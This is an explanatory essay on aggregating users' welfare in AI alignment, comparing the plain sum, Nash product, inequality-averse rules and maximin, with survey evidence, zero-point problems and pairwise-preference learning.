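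Numbers like that matter if every user is a separate component. In a service with a million other users, a gain of only about 0.00007% for each of them would make up for halving one person's level under the Nash product. Someone who objects to sacrificing one person for many trivial benefits will therefore find the Nash product only a little better than the sum, though defenders of aggregation can reply that a million tiny gains do add up to something.

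Finite weights have the same limitation. If a point for A counts five times as much as a point for C, five points for C always offset one point lost by A. Giving the worst-off absolute priority requires a rule under which no gain elsewhere counts until the lowest level is as high as possible. Maximin does this, but it leaves the planner indifferent between all options with the same lowest level. Chen and Hooker describe a refinement, the lexicographic maximum, in which the planner raises the lowest level as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

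The Nash product comes close to absolute priority only at zero. If one component is at zero, the product is zero however high the others are, so any option that keeps every component above zero is better. If a component is at 0.01, large enough gains elsewhere can still offset any further loss short of zero. A company that wants to guarantee a minimum level should therefore set it as a separate constraint.

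### Twelve units of effort

Suppose a company has twelve units of training effort to divide among three new groups, F, G and H, who all start at zero. Each unit raises F by 1 point, G by 2 or H by 3, with no diminishing returns.

| Aggregator | Effort for F, G, H | Levels of F, G, H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0, 0, 12 | 0, 0, 36 | 36 |
| ε = 0.5 | 2, 4, 6 | 2, 8, 18 | 28 |
| Nash product | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 8, 12 | 24 |
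| ε = 2 | 5.3, 3.7, 3.0 | 5.3, 7.4, 9.1 | 21.8 |
| Maximin | 6.5, 3.3, 2.2 | 6.5 each | 19.6 |

Maximising the plain sum puts all the effort into H, because a unit of effort spent on any other group produces less. Maximising the Nash product splits the effort equally whatever each group's return, as with the thirty hours of specialist time, so each group's level is proportional to its return.

The leak formula explains where each division stops. When effort moves from H to F, H loses three points for every point F gains, a leak of two thirds. Under the Nash product, this transfer is acceptable until H is only three times as well off as F, the ratio of 12 to 4. At ε = 2, it is acceptable until H is only about 1.7 times as well off.

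Levels of 4, 8 and 12 give the same Nash product as 7.3 for everyone, which is their geometric mean. The company can bring everyone only to 6.5, which gives a lower product, so maximizing the product stops short of full equality. The 7.3 figure is Atkinson's "equally distributed equivalent", a measure economists usually apply to incomes.

Fixed weights lead to all-or-nothing divisions. The company multiplies each group's return by its weight and gives everything to the group with the largest result. With weights of 5, 2 and 1, the weighted returns are 5, 4 and 3, and F gets all the effort. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, they are 3, 4 and 3, and G gets it all, so a modest change in F's weight moves F from 12 points to none. Weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 make the weighted returns equal, so the company isn't forced to an extreme, but every division then scores the same, including those that give two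 groups nothing.

Updated 1/u weights again lead to the Nash division, because at levels of 4, 8 and 12 the weighted returns are all 1/4.

The all-or-nothing result depends on returns that never diminish. If the tenth unit of effort did less for H than the first, a utilitarian might also spend some effort on F and G. Returns can also stay constant up to a cap, as in Chen and Hooker's study of bank loans. They trained a model on German credit records to predict which applicants would repay, then divided a fund of 5,000 among 200 applicants who had each asked for up to 100. An applicant's level was the loan size times the predicted chance of repayment.

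Maximising the sum favoured applicants over 35, who had better credit records on average. Maximising the Nash product narrowed the gap between age groups but reduced efficiency somewhat. The predicted chance of repayment only rescales an applicant's level, and rescaling doesn't change which loans maximise the Nash product, so everyone gets the same loan unless they asked for less. If the requests are evenly spread between 0 and 100, that loan is about 29. The age gap therefore narrows because the bank's predictions no longer affect its lending, and a likely defaulter gets as much as a safe borrower. Chen and Hooker describe default as devastating for home buyers, but their measure counts a defaulted loan as zero instead of as a harm.

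### The price of fairness

In the twelve-unit example, the company gives up 12 of a possible 36 points by choosing the Nash product over the sum. In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) introduced the title term for the share of the largest possible total that a planner gives up by following a fairer rule. Here that share is 33% for the Nash product and 45% for maximin.

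They also worked out how high the price can get. Their main bounds assume that levels are never negative, that the available levels form a closed, bounded and convex set, and that every component has the same highest achievable level. With n components, the price of using the Nash product is then at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n

and the price of using maximin is at most 1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

| Number of components | Nash product, at most | Maximin, at most |
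|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 9 | 44% | 64% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) improves the first figure for the Nash product to 6.7%. The original formula is already exact when n is a square number, as in the other three rows.

A small computer network reaches the 25% bound. Two links can each carry one unit of data. Two short flows each use a different link, and two long flows each need both links. The largest total is 2, with both short flows at full speed and the long ones at zero. Under the Nash product, the short flows get 1/2 each and the long flows 1/4 each, for a total of 1.5. With ten links, ten short flows and ninety long ones, the total falls from 10 to 1.9, which is the 81% loss in the table.

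The word "price" reflects the utilitarian's point of view. In the larger network, accepting an 81% lower sum gives service to ninety flows that would otherwise have none. Someone who thinks the sum is the wrong measure of value won't regard all of that reduction as a loss.

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, also calculate the reverse, which they call the price of efficiency: how far the lowest level falls below the one maximin would achieve, as a share of the maximin level. In the twelve-unit example, it is 39% for the Nash product, because F gets 4 instead of 6.5, and 100% for the plain sum. Under the same assumptions as before, with four components, the worst cases for the Nash product are a 25% loss of total and a 56% loss at the bottom. At ε = 2, the worst-case losses are nearly equal, at about 30% of the total and 32% at the bottom.

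They suggest that a planner could use these bounds to choose ε. They say a planner with four components who would give up at most a fifth of the total should choose an ε of about 1, but by their own formula the bound falls to 20% only at about 0.6. They add that values above 2 are barely worth considering, because the planner might as well use maximin. In the twelve-unit example, however, going from ε = 2 to maximin gives up another 10% of the total and raises the lowest level by 25%, a difference many planners would notice.

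In practice, fairer rules can reduce the total by much less than the bounds allow. Bertsimas and colleagues tested the rules on flight schedules for four American airlines on two days of bad weather. Each airline's level was the reduction in its delays compared with the existing system, which follows the original schedule. Maximising the sum cut total delay by roughly 10%, but some airlines got no reduction. Fairer rules spread the gains more evenly, with a fairly small loss in total reduction.

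For three components with equal highest levels, the bound is less than 18%. The price of fairness in the twelve-unit example is 33%, which is above that bound because the highest levels are unequal (12 for F, 24 for G and 36 for H). *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* gives a formula for unequal highest levels, and for these three the bound is 34%, so the example is close to the worst case. The bound rises as the highest levels become more unequal, and it is highest when one component could gain a lot and all the others very little.

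Even then, maximizing the Nash product gives every component at least 1/n of its own maximum, provided the set of options is convex. Where the product is highest, the percentage changes from moving to any other option add up to at most zero. In a move to the option that is best for H, each of the other n − 1 components can lose at most 100%, so H can gain at most (n − 1) × 100%, and its maximum is at most n times its current level. The same holds for every component, so the Nash total is at least 1/n of the sum of all the maxima, and the price of fairness is at most 1 − 1/n, or about 67% for three components.

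A developer can also reduce the price of fairness to zero by changing the units. If the company scores each group as a share of its own maximum, one unit of effort raises any group's score by 1/12. Every division of effort then has the same total score, so the price of fairness is zero, although the Nash division still gives each group four units. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* accepts this kind of rescaling when the numbers only represent preferences, but not when they measure something comparable, such as years of healthy life, minutes of delay or money. A company that reports a low price of fairness should therefore say whether it rescaled the scores first.

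### When the aggregators agree

If effort is equally productive for everyone, fairness does not reduce the total, even without rescaling. If each unit had raised F, G or H by 2 points, every division would have totalled 24, so a utilitarian would have been indifferent between them, and every ε above zero would have selected 8 points each. If returns had been equal and diminishing, a utilitarian would have chosen the equal division too.

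The rules can also agree when some people gain and others lose. Atkinson (1970) studied income distributions with the same average and compared their Lorenz curves, which show what share of the total the poorest 10%, 20% and so on receive. Every rule that follows the transfer principle ranks two such distributions the same way if their curves don't cross, but the ranking depends on the rule if they do.

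When options have different totals, a developer can compare running totals instead of shares by sorting each option's levels from lowest to highest and adding them up one at a time. If one option's running total is at least as high as the other's at every step, it ranks at least as high for every ε of zero or more. Levels of 3, 6 and 11 give running totals of 3, 9 and 20, while levels of 2, 7 and 10 give 2, 9 and 19. The first option is therefore at least as good under the plain sum, the Nash product and maximin, even though its middle level is lower.

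The choice of ε matters only when the running totals cross. Levels of 3, 7 and 7 give running totals of 3, 10 and 17, while 4, 4 and 9 give 4, 8 and 17. The plain sum ranks them equally. The Nash product is higher for the first, at 147 against 144, but the second ranks higher at ε = 2 and under maximin. Fixed weights can produce a different ranking from all of these rules even when the running totals don't cross, as they did when they placed plan T above plan Q.

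## Which trade-offs people accept

Okun's 60% was one economist's opinion, but researchers have since put similar choices to students, online workers and samples of the general public. Most participants will give up some of the total to help whoever has least, so few follow the plain sum. They disagree widely about how much to give up, and their answers depend on how the researcher asks.

### The sum against the product

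Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared the plain sum and the Nash product directly. They asked American online workers to imagine that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups, and to pick the "best compromise". In one scenario, the proposals cut the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts, in dollars:

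| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Plain sum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | **203** | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | **132,651** |

In other versions, the numbers stood for days of waiting saved, minutes of travel saved or years of life gained.

Each condition of the experiment produced 216 answers to scenarios in which the two rules disagreed. Participants who saw only the numbers chose the Nash option 116 times (54%) and the sum's option 37 times (17%). With charts, participants chose the Nash option 67% to 76% of the time. Most preferred it even when the only chart they saw gave the sum's option the largest area.

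The answers given without charts are less reliable. When both rules favoured the same proposal, participants picked it only 42% of the time without charts, compared with 64% to 76% with charts and 33% expected from guessing. Only one applicant in five had passed the qualifying test, so the participants were unusually careful readers.

The phrase "best compromise" may steer people towards a middle option. In the scenario above, anyone with an ε above about 0.47 prefers proposal three, so choosing it doesn't show a preference for the Nash product specifically. Moore and colleagues did find that participants preferred the Nash option to the maximin option where the two differed. They also tested a sum with a penalty for gaps between groups. The Nash option was more popular wherever the two rules disagreed, but at two moderate penalty settings they always chose the same option. The study is therefore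 good evidence that people are moderately averse to inequality, and weaker evidence that they favour multiplying in particular.

The result also depends on how people read the numbers. Suppose the table showed years of life gained, and everyone could otherwise expect to live to 70. Proposal three has the higher product of gains, but proposal two has the higher product of whole lifespans (71 × 171 × 171, against 121 × 121 × 121). Someone who picks proposal three may be judging only the gains, or judging whole lifespans with an ε above about 1.6.

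Moore and colleagues also checked how often the rules disagree in existing data. The rules disagreed on 1,521 of 98,694 everyday moral dilemmas, about 1.5%, and on about 1% of cases in two other datasets. The researchers describe these figures as rough. In one dilemma, Owen wants to patch things up between his friend Jake and Jake's girlfriend by sending her flowers in Jake's name. The components are moral considerations, such as Jake's wellbeing and the girlfriend's right not to be deceived. The sum comes out against sending the flowers, and the product comes out in favor.

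Several language models answered the same scenarios. When the rules gave different answers, GPT-4 chose the Nash option even more often than people did. But when the rules gave the same answer, GPT-4 often missed it. With levels of 1, 51 and 101, it beat chance in only one of four conditions, although it did better with randomly drawn levels. It could usually find the largest sum or product when asked to, so arithmetic was probably not the main problem. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how current models would choose.

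### Putting a number on the aversion

Health economists often estimate ε itself. *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of 965 American adults. In the questionnaire, the poorest fifth of people can expect 58 years of healthy life and the richest fifth 72. Respondents chose between two programmes. Programme A adds 3 healthy years for the poorest fifth and 7 for the richest. Programme B adds 3 for the richest fifth, while its gain for the poorest starts at 8 and falls by one with each question until it reaches 2. Each aggregation rule implies a different point for switching from B to A.

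| Rule | B is better if the poorest fifth gains more than |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | 7 years |
| Nash product | 6.3 years |
| ε = 2 | 5.6 years |
| Maximin | 3 years |

The median respondent still chose B at 4 years but switched to A at 3, which Shimamoto and colleagues convert to an ε of 9.1. *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (Robson, Asaria and colleagues, 2016) found a median ε of 10.95 among 244 people.

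Both values are far above the Nash product's 1, but they are less extreme in the survey's setting because the health gap is small. The richest fifth has only 1.24 times as many healthy years as the poorest, so an ε of 9.1 makes a year for the poorest count about seven times as much as a year for the richest. In the three-plan example, where group C starts five times as high as group A, the same ε would make a point for A count about 2.3 million times as much as a point for C. A company shouldn't copy an ε from a health survey into an objective with a different scale.

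*Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, a tutorial for health economists, recommends translating the inequality-aversion parameter ε into the equally distributed equivalent, because the raw number is hard to interpret. For example, the average across the poorest and richest fifths is 65 healthy years. At an ε of 9.1, giving both groups 61.9 years would be as good as the present unequal distribution. Under the Nash product, both groups would need 64.6 years.

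The American respondents were also sharply divided. Shimamoto and colleagues analysed only the 440 whose answers followed a consistent pattern, and just 35 of them gave the median answer. Another 154 chose B all seven times, even at the end, when B gave both fifths less than A did. A further 132 chose A all seven times, even at the start, when B had the larger total and gave more to the poorest. Almost two thirds therefore never changed their answer as the numbers changed. Some of them may hold extreme views, and others may have picked a programme without studying the figures.

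Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked about life satisfaction instead, in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*. Their 300 British participants rated five imaginary lives, with median scores of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Then, in the role of a policymaker, they chose between a policy that gave everyone a middling life and one that gave some people a better life and the rest a worse one. The policy would affect them too, but they didn't know whether they would gain or lose. The researchers lowered the odds of losing in steps, from 1 in 2 to 1 in 5, 1 in 10 and eventually 1 in a million, until the participant accepted the unequal policy.

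In each choice between lives, the median participant refused the unequal policy at odds of 1 in 5 and accepted it at 1 in 10. Cooper and colleagues express this as a ratio of 6.1, so the step down matters about six times as much as the step up. They don't estimate ε, but the median ratings can be used for a rough estimate. The ratio would be 1 under the plain sum of the ratings and between 1.3 and 1.7 under their Nash product, while a ratio of 6.1 corresponds to an ε of roughly 3 to 7, depending on which lives the participant is comparing.

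The average life satisfaction in the UK is 7.45. The median participant's answers imply that the actual distribution is only as good as one in which everyone scores 5.7. But people tend to overestimate small probabilities, and many of the choices involved very small ones. When Cooper and colleagues corrected for a typical degree of overestimation, their largest estimate of the drop below the average fell from 1.8 points to 0.7.

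### Choosing a rule instead of an outcome

In the experiments Frohlich and Oppenheimer describe in *Choosing Justice* (1992), groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland discussed several rules for distributing income and chose one, usually by unanimous vote. In most of the experiments, the researchers then picked a distribution that fitted the rule and paid each student a randomly assigned income from it. This gave the students a reason to care about every income in the distribution.

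Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, 78% chose the highest average income with a guaranteed floor. Ten chose the highest average without a floor, as Harsanyi had predicted, and one chose the highest possible floor, as Rawls had predicted. In the discussions, students said they didn't want anyone to starve, but they also wanted to keep the incentive to work and their own chance of becoming rich. The floors they set averaged between $10,300 and $11,300 a year in North America, close to a poverty line of about $10,000, and $19,700 in Poland.

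A rule that combines a floor with a high average gives absolute priority to anyone below the floor and none to anyone above it, unlike the plain sum, an equity-weighted sum or the Nash product. In the three-plan example, a floor of 2 leads to plan P, a floor of 3 or 4 leads to plan Q, and no plan meets a floor of 5.

The rule divides the twelve units of effort differently from the Nash product. With a floor of 4, the company would spend four units on F and two on G, bringing both to 4, and the other six on H, bringing it to 18, for a total of 26. Under the Nash product, F also reaches 4, but the company spends more effort on G and less on H, so the total is only 24. Someone who still cares about G's position once it has reached the floor will prefer the Nash division.

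Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, ran five studies on how an AI assistant should help a group, and analysed the answers of 2,101 people. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees, where some fields had far more trees than others. The participant chose whether the assistant should help the worst-off or maximise the group's harvest. Some chose behind a veil of ignorance, before learning which field they had, and the rest already knew.

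The veil multiplied the odds of choosing to help the worst-off by 9.3 in the first study and by between 2.2 and 4.5 in the next three. In the fifth, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only the charts, and found no clear effect. The wording may therefore explain part of the earlier effect, since one description mentioned the players who were "most disadvantaged". Participants had only two options, so nobody could choose a compromise such as the Nash product or a floor.

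### Risk, fairness and living with inequality

People who choose without knowing their own position may help the worst-off because they think it is fair or because they fear ending up among them. A developer needs to know which motive is at work, because a utilitarian following Harsanyi would put risk aversion into each person's utility, while priority for the badly-off belongs in the aggregator. If the utility levels already include risk aversion, a developer who estimates the aggregator's ε from these choices may count the same attitude twice.

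Several results suggest that fear isn't the whole explanation. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, measured participants' attitudes to risk with lottery tickets. They found only one weak link between these attitudes and the principles people supported. Risk-takers were slightly keener on maximin, the opposite of what fear would predict. In the first study by Weidinger and colleagues, attitudes to risk explained 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness explained 51%. But participants wrote their explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons. The veil also had an effect when participants had nobody to treat fairly, because they knew that the rest of the group were computer programs.

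Cooper and colleagues have the most direct comparison, because the same people made choices for society and about risks to their own lives. The median ratio was 6.1 for society and 2.2 for the personal choices. Someone choosing like Harsanyi's observer would have given the same answer to both. People who were cautious for themselves also tended to be cautious for society, so the choices for society probably reflect some risk aversion and some dislike of inequality. The comparison is imperfect because the personal choices came first and were about medical treatment.

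Dislike of inequality can also be partly selfish. *E‐learning and health inequality aversion* separates people's dislike of inequality involving their own position from their dislike of inequality in society as a whole, and *How does exposure to COVID-19 influence health and income inequality aversion?* similarly separates inequality's effect on a person's own life from that person's judgement about society. One student in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups wanted a floor partly because poverty would lead to crime, which costs everyone money. A utilitarian can count that cost in each person's level without changing the aggregator.

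### Does it matter what most people think?

A popular rule can still be wrong. A majority might overlook a small group's interests or misunderstand what the rule would do. A utilitarian can also argue that survey answers reflect the intuitions about money that make equal splits look better than they are. Weidinger and colleagues accept that their results can inform the choice of principles but can't settle it.

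They argue that the public should be asked because people disagree deeply about morality, and a developer who builds in a favourite theory imposes it on everyone who rejects it. A system that serves the public needs a rule that people with different beliefs can endorse. This is a strong argument for letting the public choose, but it doesn't prove that the chosen rule is morally best. Frohlich and Oppenheimer go further and treat agreement under impartial conditions as evidence of what is fair.

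People's endorsement of a principle counts for more if they keep it when they stand to lose by it. In their second study, Weidinger and colleagues gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. Among participants who had chosen to help the worst-off and now stood to lose by it, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil of ignorance kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among those who had chosen to maximise the harvest and now stood to lose by it, only 29% of the veil group kept their principle.

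It is less clear which rule the public would endorse for an AI system. The students liked a floor partly because they thought it preserved the incentive to work, which has little to do with how well an assistant serves different users. The participants came from only a few countries, while a widely used assistant has users worldwide. In the American health survey, 74% of the analysed answers were either too favourable to the rich or too egalitarian to fit any ε of zero or more.

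Discussion may help people reach agreement. Among Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups that needed a unanimous vote, every group that could keep talking agreed. The only seven that failed were in Poland, where the experimenters had stopped the discussion after five minutes. A company that wants its users' endorsement would probably learn more by letting them discuss plans such as P, Q and T than by averaging their separate answers to a questionnaire.

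## Units, zero points and what preference data reveal

Users can discuss plans P, Q and T sensibly because every level is a number of requests out of twenty. Few real scores have such a clear unit and zero point. Somebody chose both for every satisfaction rating, safety score and learned reward, and a different choice can change which plan an aggregator selects.

### Changing the unit and moving the zero

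Two changes to the three-plan example show what each rule depends on. In the first, the team that tests group C reports its results in tens of requests, so a level of 17 becomes 1.7. In the second, the company tests thirty requests instead of twenty. The extra ten are easy and every version of the assistant handles them all, so every level rises by 10.

| | Plan P | Plan Q | Plan T |
|---|---|---|---|
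| Plain sum, C in tens | 8.7 | 10 | **12.5** |
| Nash product, C in tens | 17 | **20** | 16 |
| Fixed weights of 1/starting level, C in tens | 3.7 | 4.0 | **5.3** |
| Plain sum, 10 added to every level | **54** | 49 | 47 |
| Nash product, 10 added to every level | **4,860** | 4,200 | 3,780 |
| Fixed weights of 1/starting level, 10 added to every level | **3.35** | 3.17 | 3.18 |

When C's results are measured in units of ten points, the plain sum selects T instead of P, because C's seven-point gain under P now adds only 0.7. The Nash product still selects Q, as it did when group A's scores were tripled.

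The easy requests have the opposite effect. They add 30 to every plan's sum, so P still has the highest sum, but the plan with the highest Nash product changes from Q to P. Plan Q doubled A's level before, but now raises it only from 12 to 14, or 17%. Plan P raises C's level from 20 to 27, or 35%. Ten easy requests are far more than needed, since adding anything above 1.2 to each person's level puts P ahead of Q. A developer who pads a test with easy questions therefore brings the Nash product's ranking closer to the plain sum's, perhaps without noticing.

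Weights equal to one over the starting level cancel the units. Reporting C in tens lowers its starting level from 10 to 1 but raises its weight from 1/10 to 1, so every total stays the same. The ranking under these weights still depends on the zero, and the easy requests change the top option from T to P. With other power weights, the ranking depends on both the units and the zero. If the weight is one over the square of the starting level, reporting C in tens makes C's part of the total ten times as large, because a lower starting level gets a larger weight. T still comes first, but P overtakes Q. If the team reported C in twenties, P would come first.

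The next table shows which changes can alter the order of the plans, assuming that the company recomputes any weights from the new numbers.

| Aggregator | Multiplying one component's scale | Adding a constant to one component | Adding the same constant to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Can alter it | Never | Never |
| Nash product | Never | Can alter it | Can alter it |
| Fixed weights of 1/starting level | Never | Can alter it | Can alter it |
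| Power weights with other exponents | Can alter it | Can alter it | Can alter it |
| Rank weights, maximin | Can alter it | Can alter it | Never |

Rank weights and maximin both require levels that the company can compare across groups, because it has to know which group is worst off. If C's level is measured in tens, C starts at 1 and appears to be the worst off. Maximin then selects plan P, which helps C even though C is actually the best off.

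### Levels at or below zero

The Nash product also has a problem with its zero point. If there is a fourth group, D, whose language the assistant can't handle at all under any plan, every plan has a product of zero. The rule then can't rank the plans, even though they still differ for A, B and C. The company could leave D out of the calculation, but then its objective would give it no reason to start helping D.

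A level just above zero causes a different problem. Let D be at 0.01 under plans P and Q and at 0.02 under plan T. The products are 1.7, 2.0 and 3.2, so T comes first. In a test of 2,000 requests, D's two levels differ by a single good answer, one versus two. That difference could easily be luck, yet it outweighs all the changes in the other three groups' levels. Higher inequality aversion makes this worse. At ε = 2, D contributes −100 to the total under Q and −50 under T, while the other groups together contribute less than one point under either plan.

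The Nash product stops making sense when utility levels are negative. Levels of −3 and −4 multiply to 12, while levels of 2 and 5 multiply to only 10, and lowering both negative levels would raise their product further. Negative levels are common in training, where developers subtract penalties for long or badly formatted answers. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) note in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that the product is meaningful only if every utility is strictly positive.

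### Four repairs

Developers can keep the Nash product usable in several ways. Each is a choice about who gets priority, even though it looks like a technical detail.

| Repair | How it works | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | Add a constant δ to every level before multiplying | How much priority the worst-off get |
| Floor | Count any level below δ as δ | Where further losses stop counting |
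| Straight line | Use the logarithm above δ and its tangent below | The largest weight that anyone can have |
| Disagreement point | Subtract a fallback d_i from each level | What each component can insist on keeping |

Programmers often add a tiny offset to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With an offset of 0.001, a small gain for a group at zero counts about 10,000 times as much as the same gain for a group at 10. With an offset of 1, it counts 11 times as much, and with an offset of 10, only twice as much. The offset has at least as much influence as the choice of ε.

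An offset also makes the product's ranking depend on units again, so a developer who chose the product because the scores had no common unit loses that advantage. With an offset of 1, Q comes first in the three-plan example with 330, against 324 for P and 270 for T. If the company then reports C in tens and keeps the same offset, T comes first with 67.5, against 60 for Q.

A floor of 1 solves the problem with group D's noisy results, since 0.01 and 0.02 both count as 1 and Q ranks first again. But the company then gets no credit for raising D from 0 to 0.9 and no penalty for letting a group fall from 0.9 to 0, so the objective ignores gains and losses below 1, where people are worst off.

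The straight line avoids this. Below δ, the score continues as log δ + (u_i − δ)/δ, so every point still counts, at a constant weight of 1/δ. If δ is 0.5, a small gain for anyone below that level counts 20 times as much as the same gain for a group at 10. The formula also works for negative levels. Its weakness is that the developer has to defend a particular maximum weight, but an offset involves the same choice and makes it less visible.

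Using a disagreement point comes closest to Nash's own theory. Because the developer measures each group's fallback on the same scale as its level, changing a group's unit still makes no difference. The fallback is hard to choose. An obvious candidate is the current assistant, with levels of 2, 5 and 10. Under P only C gains, and under Q only A gains, so both products are zero. Under T, the changes are +6, −1 and −5, which multiply to 30. A program that maximized the product without checking for losses would select T, because two losses multiply to a positive number. A bargainer would reject T, since B and C do better without an agreement, and would have no basis for choosing between P and Q.

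The company can use an older assistant, with levels of 1, 4 and 8, as the fallback. The gains are then 1, 1 and 9 under P, for a product of 9, and 3, 1 and 2 under Q, for a product of 6. Plan T is ruled out because it leaves C below its fallback. The company therefore chooses P, but it would have chosen Q if the fallback were zero for everyone.

Measuring from the worst possible outcome keeps every level positive, but that outcome may be far below a useless assistant, because an assistant can do harm as well as fail to help. If the company decides that the worst conceivable assistant is ten points below a useless one, it adds 10 to every level and will select P.

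### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) had to make these choices in public. Its Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person into one score for each country. Until 2009, the UNDP averaged the three component scores. In 2010 it switched to their geometric mean, so that a high score on one component would no longer fully make up for a low score on another.

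Each component score is the country's distance above a minimum, as a share of the distance from that minimum to a maximum. The UNDP takes the logarithm of income first. The maximums don't affect the ranking under a geometric mean, because changing one multiplies every country's index by the same factor. The minimums matter a great deal because they are the zero points. In 2010 they were a life expectancy of 20 years, no schooling, and an income of $163 a year, the lowest on record.

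Zimbabwe held that record, with an income of $176 in the 2010 report. Its scores were about 0.43 for life expectancy, 0.52 for education and 0.012 for income. The old method would have averaged these to 0.32. The geometric mean was 0.14, the lowest of any country in the report.

The economist Martin Ravallion (2012) examined the exchange rates behind the new formula in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*. The extra annual income that raises the index as much as one more year of life expectancy is approximately

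income × log(income / minimum income) / (life expectancy − 20)

For Zimbabwe, with a life expectancy of 47, this comes to about 50 cents. In the richest countries it is almost $9,000. Ravallion warned that a poor country could let its health system collapse and still see its index rise with a little economic growth. Averaging the same three scores would have put Zimbabwe's figure at about $18, still low but 36 times as high.

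Zimbabwe's income score was so close to zero that a tiny rise in income increased it by a large percentage, and the geometric mean depends on percentage changes. Ravallion preferred a formula that applies diminishing returns to each component separately and then adds the results.

In *The HDI 2010: New Controversies, Old Critiques*, Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi (2011) replied that the new index measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, so its exchange rates aren't prices for human life. In their view, the rate is low in poor countries because a little more income there greatly expands what people can do.

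This is a fair answer to the charge that the UNDP valued Zimbabwean lives at 50 cents a year, but it doesn't explain why the rate should depend so heavily on the minimum income. If the UNDP had set the minimum at $100, as it did a year later, the same figures would have given Zimbabwe an index of 0.26 instead of 0.14, and an extra year of life would have counted for about $3.70, even though nobody's capabilities would have changed.

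### What one comparison per person hides

The UNDP had data in years and dollars, but developers who train on human feedback usually have only pairwise comparisons, which give no absolute levels.

Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half of the population and 1 to the other half. The plain sum ranks them equally. The Nash product favours the first because its geometric mean is 2, while the second's is 1.73. If each person compares the two answers once, half will pick the first and half the second. The votes would split the same way if the two answers swapped values, so the developer can't tell from these votes which answer divides people.

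People who have no preference can also produce an even split if they have to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when the data can separate lasting differences between people from the effects of forced choice.

Even the plain sum requires information the developer doesn't have. The pooled comparisons don't determine the average reward, as the earlier example of a small majority with mild preferences showed, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that standard training on anonymous comparisons can therefore miss the answer with the highest average. How much average reward is lost depends partly on how people choose. Suppose everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the chance of picking one answer over another follows the Bradley-Terry model, with the difference in rewards multiplied by a number η. Setting η = 1 gives the ordinary model,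 while at η = 20 people almost always pick an answer that is better by a full point.

Suppose 30% of users value answer M at 1 and answer N at 0, while the other 70% value M at 0 and N at 0.1. The average is 0.30 for M and 0.07 for N, so a utilitarian chooses M.

| | Share of choices won by M |
|---|---|
| η = 1 | 55% |
| η = 20 | 38% |

When choices are noisy, people with a weak preference for N often pick M by mistake, so M wins. With little noise, a weak preference produces nearly as many votes as a strong one, and N wins even though its average is less than a quarter of M's. Consistent annotators are worse for this purpose than erratic ones, because a person's mistakes indicate how much they care.

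Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, whose work Halpern and colleagues survey, measured how much average reward could be lost. Their measure, distortion, is the highest average reward any policy could achieve divided by the average reward the trained policy achieves, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. A distortion of 4 means that another policy might have given the population four times the average reward.

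For large η, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2 from one comparison per person. Nash learning from human feedback, the method based on the Nash equilibrium, achieves this bound. Standard reward modelling does worse. Without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, its worst-case distortion is at least about η, and the best upper bound in the survey grows with η². The η/2 and η figures become accurate only as η grows.

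Nash learning keeps its guarantee when developers add the penalty back, provided they compare the result with policies that move no further from the original model. These results are all worst cases and concern the plain sum. A low distortion does not show how the reward is spread over the population.

### Asking each person for a little more

Ge and colleagues learn more from comparisons by making stronger assumptions. They describe each answer as a list of features and assume that a user's utility is a weighted sum of those features. They also scale every user's list of weights to length 1, and assume that the developer can find a pair of answers that differ in any chosen combination of features.

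Under these conditions, one comparison per user is enough for the plain sum. The developer shows each user a random pair of answers and records the preferred answer's features minus the other's. Averaged over the pairs a user could be shown, the parts of these differences that are irrelevant to the user's tastes cancel out, so the average difference points in the direction of the user's weights. Averaging over many users gives the population's average weights, and applying these to an answer's features gives its average utility.

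The same data can't show how utility is spread. In a simple example, answers vary only in formality and length. In one population, half of the users like formal answers, half like casual ones, and nobody cares about length. In the other, half like long answers, half like short ones, and nobody cares about formality. The developer has two questions, one offering a long formal answer or a short casual one, and the other offering a short formal answer or a long casual one.

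| Population | Choose formal in question 1 | Choose formal in question 2 | Choose formal both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided over formality | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Divided over length | 50% | 50% | 0% |

If each user answers only one question, the two populations look identical. A developer who wants to avoid large differences between users should choose a middling level of formality for the first population and a middling length for the second, but can't tell which population they have. If each user answers both questions, the developer can tell. In the first population, a user who likes formal answers picks the formal one both times. In the second, a user who likes long answers picks the formal one once and the casual one once.

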